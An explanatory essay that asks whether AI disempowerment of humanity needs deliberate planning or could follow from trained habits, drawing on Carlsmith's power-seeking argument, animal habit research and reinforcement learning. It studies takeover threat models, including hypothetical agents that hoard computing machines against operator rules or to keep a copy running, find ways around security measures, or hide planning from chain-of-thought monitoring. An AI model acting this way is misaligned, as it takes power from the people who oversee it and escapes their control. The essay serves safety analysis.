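# Does catastrophic power-seeking by AI require deliberate planning, or could trained habits be enough?

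## The argument from power-seeking AI and the place of planning in it

The argument from power-seeking is one of the best-known reasons for fearing that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity. The argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable enough AI system with the wrong goals would try to gain and keep power over people. This could lead to disempowerment, in which nearly all humans permanently lose the ability to steer their own future.

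*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits the argument into premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and later condensed it for an Oxford University Press essay collection as *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*.

Carlsmith argues that humans have transformed their environment by planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, and that machines much better at these things could transform it too. He then singles out power-seeking from the many ways such machines might go wrong. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. Likewise, an AI system that fails without seeking power does harm only with the power it already has, and it does not resist being switched off. Carlsmith finds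 it much harder to see how such harm could reach an existential scale before people noticed and contained it.

### The six premises

The premises concern the period up to 2070, though the main reasoning does not depend on the date. Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that combine advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith calls these APS systems.
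2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they met in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended and very damaging ways, because of problems with their objectives.
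5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in total, into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith admits that "unintended" is a loose word here. He assumes it covers things like lying, stealing money, harming people and resisting shutdown. For premise 4, he suggests a threshold of more than a trillion dollars of damage.

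The first premise introduces the planning requirement, and the next three are all about APS systems. A system that gained power without planning would fall outside the argument as written, however much damage it did.

### What counts as planning

Advanced capability is the simplest of the three properties. A system has it if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can qualify. He deliberately chose a low threshold, and accepts that some systems above it might threaten nobody, even in large numbers.

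A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, guided by models of the world. Such a model represents which actions lead to which outcomes, and the system uses it to choose actions whose outcomes rate highly by the system's own criteria. Carlsmith has in mind the kind of thinking involved in arranging and taking a trip from New York to San Francisco, or in working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down.

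Strategic awareness is a further condition, which a system can meet to varying degrees. Its models must be broad and accurate enough to represent fairly well the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the world. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the models would let the system say, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans in his sense but fails this test because it models only the game.

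This argument does not commit Carlsmith to a view about what goes on inside the machine. People dispute whether even humans choose actions by consulting a model and rating the results, and he avoids that dispute with a standard he calls "close enough". A system plans if, at some level of description, what it does is near enough to that procedure that one can predict its behaviour as if it chose its actions by their modelled results. It need not use a particular algorithm, have an explicit formula for its goals or plan all the time, and it may consist of many interacting parts none of which plans. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, noted in its summary of the report that human thought would count, though it is probably not just a planning algorithm.

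This standard is broad. Even a system made up entirely of trained responses would meet it if those responses were so varied and so well fitted to its goals that an observer could predict them by asking what would serve those goals best. But the argument also needs these predictions to hold in circumstances where nobody has yet observed the system. Carlsmith warns that looser versions of his concepts might not support the prediction that a system will seek power, and that someone could move from a loose version to a strict one without noticing. He considers this one of the parts of the argument where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

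Carlsmith raises the same difficulty in a footnote about reflexes. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove, he observes, looks like a basic "if-then" wired into the nervous system, and much of life may be more like this than like planning a trip. But he adds that all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, so finding that some behaviour is made of if-thens does not settle whether it resembles planning a trip. That depends on how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are, which is a matter of degree. A traveller whose flight is cancelled is flexible enough to look for a train, whereas the reflex moves the hand in the same way even if the movement knocks over a pan of boiling water.

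A neural network may be able to plan even though it only does arithmetic, since people plan with brains made only of nerve cells. But a long and intricate series of actions doesn't prove that the system planned them.

Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner only if it makes plans in order to select outputs that promote its own objectives. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might supply a business plan if prompted with an opening line that announces an excellent one, but that alone would not make it an agentic planner. Similarly, a system with detailed knowledge of how people win and lose power, including the history of coups, is strategically aware only if it uses that knowledge in making its plans.

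### Why the argument leans on planning

The instrumental convergence hypothesis links planning to power. In Carlsmith's version, if an APS system already misbehaves, and its misbehaviour involves strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives, we should expect it by default to seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. This is because money, computing resources, influence and continued operation are useful for a very wide range of objectives, and a planner with accurate models can recognise this and act on it.

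He treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might instil habits of thought that keep a system from ever considering plans to gain power. He would welcome that but doubts it is easy to achieve, because the system would have to repeatedly overlook a fact that its own models represent.

Without planning, this reason for expecting power-seeking no longer applies, though another might. In two footnotes, Carlsmith sketches an argument that doesn't refer to agents or objectives. If a system has learned to bring about a certain kind of result across many complex circumstances, and that ability carries over to a new circumstance in which gaining power would produce the result, then we should expect it to gain power there. He thinks the case is strongest when it rests on planning, and he suspects that such a general ability would itself involve something like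 planning. But he also gives reasons for caution about judgements of this type. People have often inferred that a machine must need some human capacity because humans use it for the same task, and his impression is that such inferences have a "quite poor" record.

Carlsmith gives the example of two teams of programs that OpenAI trained to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but neither team was rewarded for handling the objects. Both learned to use them. The hiders moved blocks to shut the seekers out of their room, and later locked a ramp in the room with them before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith counts this as a rudimentary discovery that resources are useful, but says it is unclear how much planning to attribute to the players. The space was very simple and the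 players learned by reward, so the result is only slight evidence about the real world. It does show that a program can secure resources against an opponent without an informed observer being able to tell whether it planned to.

### The systems in question

Carlsmith wrote in 2021, and most of the systems that people now worry about are built around a language model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text for tasks such as generating, translating or summarising text. It is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and the weights hold what the model has learned. They ordinarily stay fixed while people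 use the model.

To produce text, the network runs everything written so far, as numbers, through its layers from first to last. This is called a forward pass, and it produces a prediction of the next word or word fragment. The software adds a fragment to the text and starts another pass, so a thousand-word reply takes at least a thousand passes. The network's computations within a pass are not in words, and readers of the reply never see them.

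A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. It is the usual form of verbalised reasoning, which is reasoning a model puts into words before or while it acts. Each step becomes part of the text the model processes as it continues, so the chain serves as scratch paper. Bengio and colleagues give an example adapted from real responses, in which a system without such steps answered a riddle about a coffee bean with "sugar cube". A system with them listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked each against the riddle and chose the bean. They say that written steps can improve accuracy and indicate how the model reached its answer. The example supports little more than an indication, because just before choosing the bean, the system remarks that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well".

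Reinforcement learning is training by reward and penalty. The model tries something, a person or an automatic check scores the output, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics, the score may depend on whether the answer is correct. Training produces a policy, a learned mapping from what the system observes to what it does. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the result, so a model that reasoned its way to the right answer would get the same reward as one that had learned to give that answer without reasoning.

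An AI agent is a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's command line. Developers build one by surrounding a model with software, known as scaffolding, that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it as text. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) identify the ability to act directly on their surroundings as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. Knowing that a system is an agent tells us little about its strategic awareness. An agent that writes a list of steps for repairing a program is planning the repair, but it may not be considering what it could gain from power.

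### The question

Could a system disempower humanity without working out, in that situation, that its actions would gain it power?

The words "in that situation" matter, since a system might plan many other things and know what power is good for, yet take a particular step towards power because similar steps had succeeded in training. The step would seem strategic to an onlooker. Carlsmith mentions squirrels burying nuts for the winter as a case where the usefulness of planning could lead one to expect more planning than there is.

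The answer affects anyone who judges a model by what it writes. Suppose that a company reads thousands of pages of a model's chains of thought and finds no sentence about gaining power. This is good news if disempowerment requires the model to work out where its actions lead, and if that takes so many steps that the model has to write them down. But the model might work it out inside its forward passes, without writing anything. Carlsmith's definition allows for this. He does not assume that it is easy to tell whether a system is planning, and he says that the outputs of a system like GPT-3 "need not tell us directly". Or the model might never have worked out where its actions lead, because training had already fixed its response. Better tools for inspecting networks might one day reveal a plan that the model never wrote down, but a search for plans would find nothing if the model was acting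 only from trained habit.

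## What separates deliberation from habit

The phrase "deliberately planning something new" combines three separate properties: whether a system compares options when it acts, whether it puts its reasoning into words, and whether the situation is new to it. Deliberation here means only that the system chooses an action by comparing the predicted results of several options when it acts. A person can do that silently, and can do it about something as familiar as which bus to catch.

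No two situations are exactly alike, so a situation counts as novel here if it differs from the practised ones in a way that makes the practised response fail. With these definitions, all eight combinations occur in everyday life.

| Compares options? | Uses words? | Novel situation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Two travellers discuss how to get home after a storm has closed the airport |
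| Yes | Yes | No | A couple talk over which of two favourite restaurants to book |
| Yes | No | Yes | An actor whose partner has missed an entrance silently weighs up two ways of filling the gap |
| Yes | No | No | A shopper looks along the checkouts and picks the queue that should move fastest |
| No | Yes | Yes | A pilot recites the usual checklist when the aircraft has a fault that it doesn't cover |
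| No | Yes | No | A pilot recites the usual checklist before an ordinary take-off |
| No | No | Yes | A British visitor to New York looks right, away from the nearest traffic, before stepping off the kerb |
| No | No | No | A chess master with seconds left on the clock plays a good move on sight |

The visitor and the pilot with the faulty aircraft both do badly, which follows from the definition of novelty. The chess master plays a good move in a position that may never have come up in any game before, because the patterns in it are familiar. By this definition, the position is not novel. Only observation can settle how far trained responses extend before they fail, and much of the disagreement about AI depends on the answer.

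When a pilot reads a checklist aloud, the words accurately predict what the pilot will do next, even though the pilot isn't weighing options. A model's chain of thought could likewise predict its actions without showing that it deliberated.

### Testing for a habit in animals

Psychologists have long had to tell habit from deliberation in animals that cannot report their reasons. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe two rival theories of why a trained rat presses a lever. Tolman thought that the rat has learned that pressing produces food. Thorndike thought that rewards strengthen the tendency to press, so the sight of the lever is enough to trigger pressing, and the rat need not expect anything. Both theories predict the same behavior as long as nothing changes.

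Deliberation and habit predict different behaviour when a reward loses its value, and the standard test, outcome devaluation, uses this difference. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then removes the lever and makes the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing no longer delivers anything, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If it presses much less than before, it must be using what it knows about the result of pressing, and psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, they call the behaviour habitual.

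In early experiments, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson found that devaluing the food reduced the rats' pressing, and in 1985 Dickinson concluded that knowledge of the link between action and goal controlled this behavior. Some pressing survived, however, and he suspected that this part was habit. Adams had already shown in a 1982 study that practice makes a difference. He gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before devaluing the food. The rats with 100 then pressed less, while the rats with 500 pressed as often as rats whose food was still good.

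A second test breaks the link between action and outcome without changing the food. Drummond and Niv explain that a rat acting on knowledge of that link should stop pressing once pressing no longer makes food more likely.

Researchers still use the devaluation test, with better controls. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse spent 45 minutes before one test drinking the flavour it had earned by pressing. Before another test, it spent the same time drinking a different flavour. It was about equally full both times, so fullness could not explain a difference in pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned.

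Failing the test is weaker evidence of habit than passing it is of deliberation. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats were sensitive to a change in the outcome after 16 training sessions and insensitive after 31, as expected. But rats were also insensitive after only two or eight sessions, when they had hardly had time to form a habit. An animal may ignore a change in the outcome because extensive practice has made its action habitual, or because it has not yet learned what the action does.

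### Stored values and calculated values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained these results with the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Both habit and deliberation, in their account, choose between actions by their value. The value Q(s, a) of action *a* in situation *s* is the chance of eventually getting the reward if the animal takes that action now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. At the end of a trial the value is simply the worth of what the animal got. Before that,

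Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, "max" picks the best action available there, and the sum runs over all the situations that might come next.

The value of an action can be found in two ways. A model-based system knows the probability and worth of each outcome, and calculates the value when needed. For the rat, pressing the lever leads to food in the tray, going to the tray leads to eating, and eating is worth 1. Working backwards gives a value of 1 for both going to the tray and pressing the lever. If the food becomes worthless, the same calculation gives 0 for both. A model-free system looks up a number that it has learned over many trials for each action in each situation. It has no model of what the actions lead to, and the stored number doesn't record what the reward was, so the number stays at 1 when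 the food becomes worthless.

Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets or pull a chain for sugar water, and has learned values of 1.0 for the lever and 0.6 for the chain. While the rat is away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets worth 0. A model-free agent then looks up 1.0 and 0.6 and presses the lever, while a model-based agent calculates 0 and 0.6 and pulls the chain. The model-free agent compares two numbers, but it isn't deliberating, because neither number is a prediction of what will happen.

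Daw and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated value and a larger β makes the agent pick the better action more consistently. With β set to 5, both agents press the lever 88 per cent of the time before the pellets lose their value. Afterwards, the model-free agent still presses it 88 per cent of the time, while the model-based agent presses it 5 per cent of the time.

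Only pressing and getting the bad pellets can correct the stored value. If each such press moves the value a tenth of the way towards 0, it falls from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59, and the chain has the higher value only after the fifth press.

Daw and colleagues argue that brains use stored values despite this inflexibility because each method is more accurate in some conditions. Calculation makes good use of limited experience, but each further step ahead adds error. Stored values take a lot of experience to become accurate, but looking them up adds almost no error. They proposed that the brain estimates how uncertain each method is and uses the more certain one. In their simulations, calculation controlled lever pressing early in training and stored values took over later. Calculation stayed in control of actions close to the reward, and of both actions when the simulated animal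 had two to choose from. Experiments on rats had found much the same pattern, so a real rat with a lever and a chain would probably have switched to the chain.

Studies of brain damage provide some evidence that the two methods are physically distinct. Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to one region, the dorsolateral striatum, left heavily trained rats sensitive to devaluation, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex made even moderately trained rats insensitive. But the separation is not clean. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave people a multistep task and found that both methods influenced their choices. A brain signal that researchers had thought was purely model-free also reflected both, in proportions that matched the choices. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a review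 of this research, much more work is needed to understand how the brain chooses between the methods.

### A software agent that reserves spare machines

The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical AI agent that processes data on rented computers. During training, jobs often turned out larger than expected, and the agent did better when it had reserved spare machines. It learned a value of 1.0 for reserving spares and 0.6 for requesting only what the job seems to need. The operator then announces that any run holding unused machines will score zero.

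A model-based agent that cares about its score recalculates, finds that reserving spares scores 0, and requests only what it needs. A model-free agent reserves the spares anyway, so it holds more computing power than its operator allows without having considered what computing power is useful for. This is a very small example of the kind of step that the question about disempowerment concerns.

Real agents are harder to test than this imaginary one. An agent built around a language model reads the new rule as text, and its training may have rewarded it many times for obeying similar rules. If it stops reserving spares, it may have worked out the consequences or may be repeating a practised response to operators' announcements. The tester needs a change unlike any in training to tell which.

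An agent that keeps reserving spare machines is just as hard to interpret. It may be acting from habit, or it may want the machines for something other than its score, such as keeping a copy of itself running, in which case the operator has devalued the wrong outcome. Breaking the link between action and outcome would help distinguish these explanations. For example, the reservation command could report success but supply no machines, with the agent able to see that none had arrived. An agent acting from habit would keep issuing the command, whereas one that wanted the machines would look for another way to get them.

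Unlike the rat, a language model also would not unlearn the habit through failure, because its weights ordinarily stay fixed during use. It might respond to a record of the failures in its input, but otherwise the habit would last until someone trained the model again.

### Experts who don't compare options

Lever pressing in rats is far simpler than the skills that could gain anyone power over people, but studies of human experts suggest that habit-like competence extends much further than this.

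Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about an unusual incident that had called for expertise. They examined 156 points at which the commander could have done something else. They found signs that the commander had compared two or more options side by side at fewer than 12 per cent of these points. At over 80 per cent, the commander had recognised the situation as typical of its kind and responded in the typical way. The first fire chief Klein interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," according to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025).

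These figures come from people's memories of their own thinking, often many months later. Klein and colleagues accepted that such reports give no direct access to mental processes. To avoid hearing what they hoped to hear, they tried to look first for signs of calculation and comparison, and considered other descriptions only when they found none. That helps with bias in the interview, but it can't reveal a comparison that the commander made too quickly to notice. The interviewers also had to work out many of the alternatives, because the officers rarely thought of themselves as choosing between options.

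Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. Its central claim, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website, is that experience can make a person's first option a plausible one. But people don't always act on recognition alone. ShadowBox Training describes experts as recognising a pattern, simulating the outcome and then acting. Suppose a commander thinks of sending a crew up the stairs, imagines the stairs giving way, and calls for a ladder instead. The commander has used a model of the world to reject one action and look for another, without listing options and comparing them.

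This is hard to call pure habit, but it also isn't the side-by-side comparison that Klein and colleagues were looking for, since the commander considers one option at a time. I would count it as deliberation if the commander prefers the ladder because of what they predict would happen on the stairs, and as habitual competence if they act on recognition alone. Carlsmith's "close enough" standard for planning would probably cover a commander who imagines the stairs collapsing, and perhaps also one who simply knows not to use them.

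The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus made a stronger claim about experts. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, they argued that people rely less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience as they acquire a skill. A learner driver might follow a rule to change into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10, while an experienced driver changes gear without consulting any rule. In a later statement that Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) quote, the brothers wrote that, when things are going normally, "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works".

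The claim that experts act without analysis applies only "when things are going normally." Gobet and Chassy, cited in Akarinohon's *Dreyfus model of skill acquisition*, object that there is no evidence for distinct stages and that experts often reason slowly, as chess players do when they look several moves ahead. The point about slow reasoning is a good objection to the idea that experts never analyse, but it has less force against the narrower claim about normal conditions. Rousse and Dreyfus themselves describe a kind of deliberation that belongs to experts. A chess master can play a strong move on sight in one position and think for twenty minutes about the next.

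So we can't tell how an expert chose from the expert's speed and silence. The firefighters' decisions do show that recognition can be enough for high-stakes choices, even in unusual incidents, at least when people have decades of relevant experience and past cases are a good guide to the present one.

### Is know-how knowledge of facts?

Philosophers have approached the same topic by asking what it is to know how to do something. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how differs from knowing that something is true. According to Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001), Ryle holds that know-how is an ability, made up of dispositions to behave in certain ways, while knowledge of a fact is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition.

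Ryle's best-known argument is a regress. If knowing how to ride a bicycle consisted of knowing facts, and using a fact always meant contemplating it, then a person would have to contemplate a proposition about riding in order to ride. But contemplating is also something people do, so it would require know-how too, and therefore another proposition to contemplate. The regress would never end, so the person could never start riding.

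Stanley and Williamson, who think that know-how is knowledge of facts, reply that the regress argument depends on reading its two assumptions differently. The first, that doing something requires know-how, is plausible only for intentional actions, since people digest their lunch without knowing how. The second, that using a fact always involves contemplating it, is plausible only if contemplating can be unintentional, as when someone turns a doorknob without stopping to think about doors. Unintentional contemplation needs no know-how, so the regress stops there.

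Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, doesn't defend Ryle's version of the regress argument, but he is dissatisfied with the reply to it and thinks a closely related argument can succeed. Part of the difficulty is that "knowing how" has more than one use. A ski instructor may know how to ski a course in record time, in the sense that they can recognise the right way to do it, without being able to do it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that many philosophers may have confused knowing how to do a thing with being able to do it.

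Answering the question about AI doesn't require settling who is right. If Stanley and Williamson are right, an agent skilled at gaining influence may know facts about how to gain it. But their reply to Ryle depends on people being able to use such facts without intentionally thinking about them, so the agent could have the knowledge and still not deliberate.

A regress argument also shows, on either view, that some competence must work without planning. If every competent action needed a plan, then making a plan, which is itself a competent action, would need an earlier plan, and nobody could begin. The argument doesn't show how much such competence can achieve by itself.

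### From reflex to verbalised planning

These cases fall roughly along a scale from reflex to verbalised planning, which the agent with the spare machines can illustrate. In the reflex case, a line in the agent's scaffolding requests two extra machines at the start of every job. In habitual competence, the model requests extra machines when a job resembles those that outgrew their machines in training. In tacit planning, the network predicts within its forward passes what would happen with and without the extra machines, and requests them because the predicted result is better, but it writes only the request. In verbalised planning, it also writes out the comparison.

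In animals, reflexes and habits are fairly distinct, because reflexes are inborn and habits are learned. In software the difference is a matter of degree, since a trained response can depend on one feature of a situation or on thousands. Trained responses can be very flexible. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* imagines a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it for food. If the experimenter puts the rat six steps away, it will probably walk six steps. The essay argues that an AI system could likewise get around obstacles in many tasks without pursuing any fixed set of outcomes across all of them. The rat's extra steps look purposeful, but we can't tell from them whether it would still walk to the lever if the food had turned bad.

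The border between tacit and verbalised planning is the easiest of the three to observe, because we can see whether a system has written its reasoning down. It is harder to tell whether the written reasoning influenced the system's choice. A model could write out two options and their results because its training rewarded text of that form, after something else had already determined its choice. That would be closer to the pilot's checklist than to the travellers' discussion.

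In theory, tacit planning differs sharply from habitual competence, because a planner's choice changes when the predicted result changes, even before the system has any new experience of the action. In practice, a system can combine the two. Daw and colleagues point out that programs commonly search a few steps ahead and then use stored values for everything beyond. Such a program deliberates about its next few moves but relies on habit to evaluate them.

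Deliberation and habit can also mix when a system chooses a long, practised routine as a single step in a plan and carries it out without considering the parts. Suppose the agent compares two ways of handling a large job and picks the routine that has worked best for large jobs. One step in that routine is to reserve every machine that nobody else is using. The agent has planned how to do the job, but it has not considered what would follow from taking all the machines.

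## The argument that disempowering humanity needs deliberate planning

If an agent takes every idle machine because that step is part of a practised routine, it gains some power without thinking about it. Someone could accept this and still argue, roughly as follows, that habits could never disempower humanity.

1. No system will have practised taking over the world and learned from its mistakes.
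2. Habits are reliable only where practice supplied valid cues and feedback.
3. People notice when something threatens their control and adapt to it, so they will find a counter to any fixed repertoire.
4. Disempowering humanity takes many steps, which must all serve one end over a long time.

Therefore a system that disempowers humanity must choose its actions by their predicted effect on its power.

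The conclusion requires deliberation, but tacit planning would satisfy it.

### Why someone might accept the premises

An AI system would have little chance to practice taking over the world, because a takeover can succeed only once and people would probably switch off or retrain a system that visibly failed at one. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a discussion with the blogger Scott Alexander, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that making advanced AI safe is extremely difficult, partly because developers can't train a system in the environment where they need it to work. A system that relied on habit to take over the world would have the same problem, because its training would have included no takeovers.

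Premise 2 draws on research into expert intuition. Gary Klein found that fire commanders rarely compare options, and he admired such intuition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain cues with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have spent a long time learning those cues with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players usually meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, even when they feel confident.

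Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician with a reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which gave them the disease. Similarly, an AI agent might learn that asking for more access always works if the "manager" in its training was a program that always agreed.

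Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a hypothetical program rewarded for achievements in the video game Minecraft. If the program is deployed in a game identical to the one it trained on, its errors will show up in training, and further training will remove them. But training doesn't protect against errors that appear only in a different environment.

Planning might work better than trained habits in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith's 2021 report calls planning a powerful and general way to get results, especially in a complex and novel environment with little opportunity for trial and error. His examples include selling products, running experiments and achieving political and military goals. Taking over the world would be an extreme example.

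Planning would also help an AI when people resist. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith discusses what AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. For example, a clever system with a firm rule against lying may find a way to mislead people that its own definition of lying doesn't cover. A planner could similarly respond to a new security measure by looking for another way to reach the same goal. A system acting from habit would have another way only if training happened to supply one.

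Premise 4 concerns persistence. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagined an agent trained to do scientific experiments that last hours or days. It might be very good at them but still forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because its training never taught it long-term memory. In a takeover that lasted years, something would have to keep the system's actions working toward the same outcome, and a plan is the obvious candidate.

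### Carlsmith's prerequisites

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* divides the planning requirement into four parts:

- Agentic planning capability. The system can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out.
- Planning-driven behaviour. A planning process produces what the system does in the particular case. A language model might be able to plan and yet write a given piece of text without planning it.
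- Adequate execution coherence. The system sticks to its plan for long enough, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.
- Takeover-inclusive search. The plans that the system considers include one for taking over. This is where strategic awareness comes in.

The second item matters most for the question about habit, because a system can have every ability on the list without using them when it takes a particular step towards power.

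A capable planner can also fail the last condition, and Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea at once if they did. A sociopath who feels no guilt might leave an elderly neighbour unrobbed only because he never thought of robbing her, and would gladly do it if the idea occurred to him.

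Carlsmith adds that the system must be motivated at least partly by outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. Taking over must also look better to the system than its best alternative, given the chance of failure and anything it would dislike doing along the way.

These last considerations affect only a system that weighs them. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of success and would have to go on the run afterwards. She weighs this against keeping her job, considering how much she minds lying and fears getting caught. A system acting on habit would make no such comparison, so poor odds would not deter it and a new, easy opportunity would not tempt it.

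The 2024 essay also makes an assumption that matters more than any item on the list. Carlsmith counts a system as trying to take over the world, or as participating in a takeover, only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help bring about a takeover. This definition rules out a takeover attempt without planning. It is a reasonable way to narrow the subject, but it doesn't settle whether humanity could lose control in some other way.

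The definition excludes every case in which humanity is disempowered without any AI system having predicted it. Suppose millions of copies of the data-processing agent each hold on to machines that their operators need, and the operators gradually lose the ability to run anything without them. None of the copies would be participating in a takeover in Carlsmith's sense. He allows in a footnote that a takeover might start with AI systems that merely seek somewhat more freedom or resources, but he expects that at some point they would aim at takeover directly. The four-premise argument is meant to show why they would have to.

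Carlsmith's 2025 essay, the second in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, keeps nearly the same list of four properties. Takeover-inclusive search becomes "consideration of rogue options", where going rogue means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, which covers much more than taking over the world. The list's role changes more. In 2024, a system needed these properties to be capable of successful takeover-seeking, whereas in 2025 they belong to "the most paradigmatic type of rogue behavior", which is the type he focuses on. That wording leaves room for other types.

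He also thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the prerequisites. He expects companies to keep building systems that meet them, since a good assistant must be able to carry out a week-long coding project or run a company. But he thinks people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work out of systems that don't engage in coherent, planning-driven behaviour.

### The same argument in a sceptic's hands

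If disempowering humanity requires a certain kind of planning, a reason to doubt that AI systems will plan that way is also a reason to doubt that they will disempower humanity. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* applies this reasoning to two well-known stories. In Evan Hubinger's story, a model develops long-term goals of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later. In Ajeya Cotra's, a model learns to want reward for its own sake and takes over to secure its supply.

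Both stories depend on Consequentialist Planning, the essay's name for the claim that training will, by default, produce systems with preferences about the world that extend beyond the current training episode and stay much the same across contexts. Under this claim, the systems choose their outputs because those outputs best satisfy these preferences.

The essay accepts that developers are training AI systems to be flexible and to be coherent, in the sense that all the parts of a system push towards one result in a given setting. But neither property requires a lasting preference. Suppose a user asks a system to make sure she is on time for a meeting next Thursday. The system might set reminders and book the meeting for an hour when she will be awake. In another episode, the same system might investigate a scientific question. It competently pursues a result both times, but the two results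 are unrelated.

The essay's point turns on the order of two quantifiers. Write P(e, O) for "the system acts in episode *e* as if pursuing outcome *O*". The evidence of competence supports

∀e ∃O P(e, O)

which says that there is some outcome the system pursues in each episode. The two stories need

∃O ∀e P(e, O)

which says that there is a single outcome it pursues in all of them. The second statement doesn't follow from the first, just as everyone can have a favourite song without there being one song that is everyone's favourite.

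According to the essay, training is also unlikely to add such a preference. A preference about the distant future would compete with the model's current task, and training tends to remove whatever interferes with the task.

This is a good criticism of the two stories, but it doesn't show that AI systems will be safe, and the essay's author says in the comments that it isn't meant to. The essay's requirement is also stricter than Carlsmith's, which is only some concern with outcomes that lasts long enough for the system to gain and use power. An agent told to help a company grow over the next five years could meet Carlsmith's condition while caring about nothing beyond its current job.

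One commenter on *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argued that a system whose goals end with the episode could spend the first half of it building a second system, which would take over and work to make the episode end well. The commenter added that an AI that can hack could make the episode last indefinitely. The example is extreme, but it shows that a goal can be dangerous in one context without recurring in every context.

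### Does competent action already have this structure?

Yudkowsky thinks capability and planning are harder to separate than the sceptic supposes. He told Ngo in 2021 that he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if certain problems turned out not to be search problems, meaning problems of finding an input whose result scores highly. The system looks for the action *a* that maximises S(R(a)), where R predicts the action's result and S scores that result. The model-based rat that stops pressing for spoiled pellets does this kind of search on a very small scale.

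Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with cars. A developer might train a system to drive red cars and refuse to drive blue ones, but couldn't make it excellent at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He said that proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating people also have more in common than it seems. If so, training a system to do enough difficult, useful work would give it general methods for getting results, and those methods would also work for gaining power.

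He did not say this of every competent system. He described GPT-3 to Ngo as an interaction between huge numbers of memorised shallow patterns. He also thought that a shallow system with enough memory and search might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human ability.

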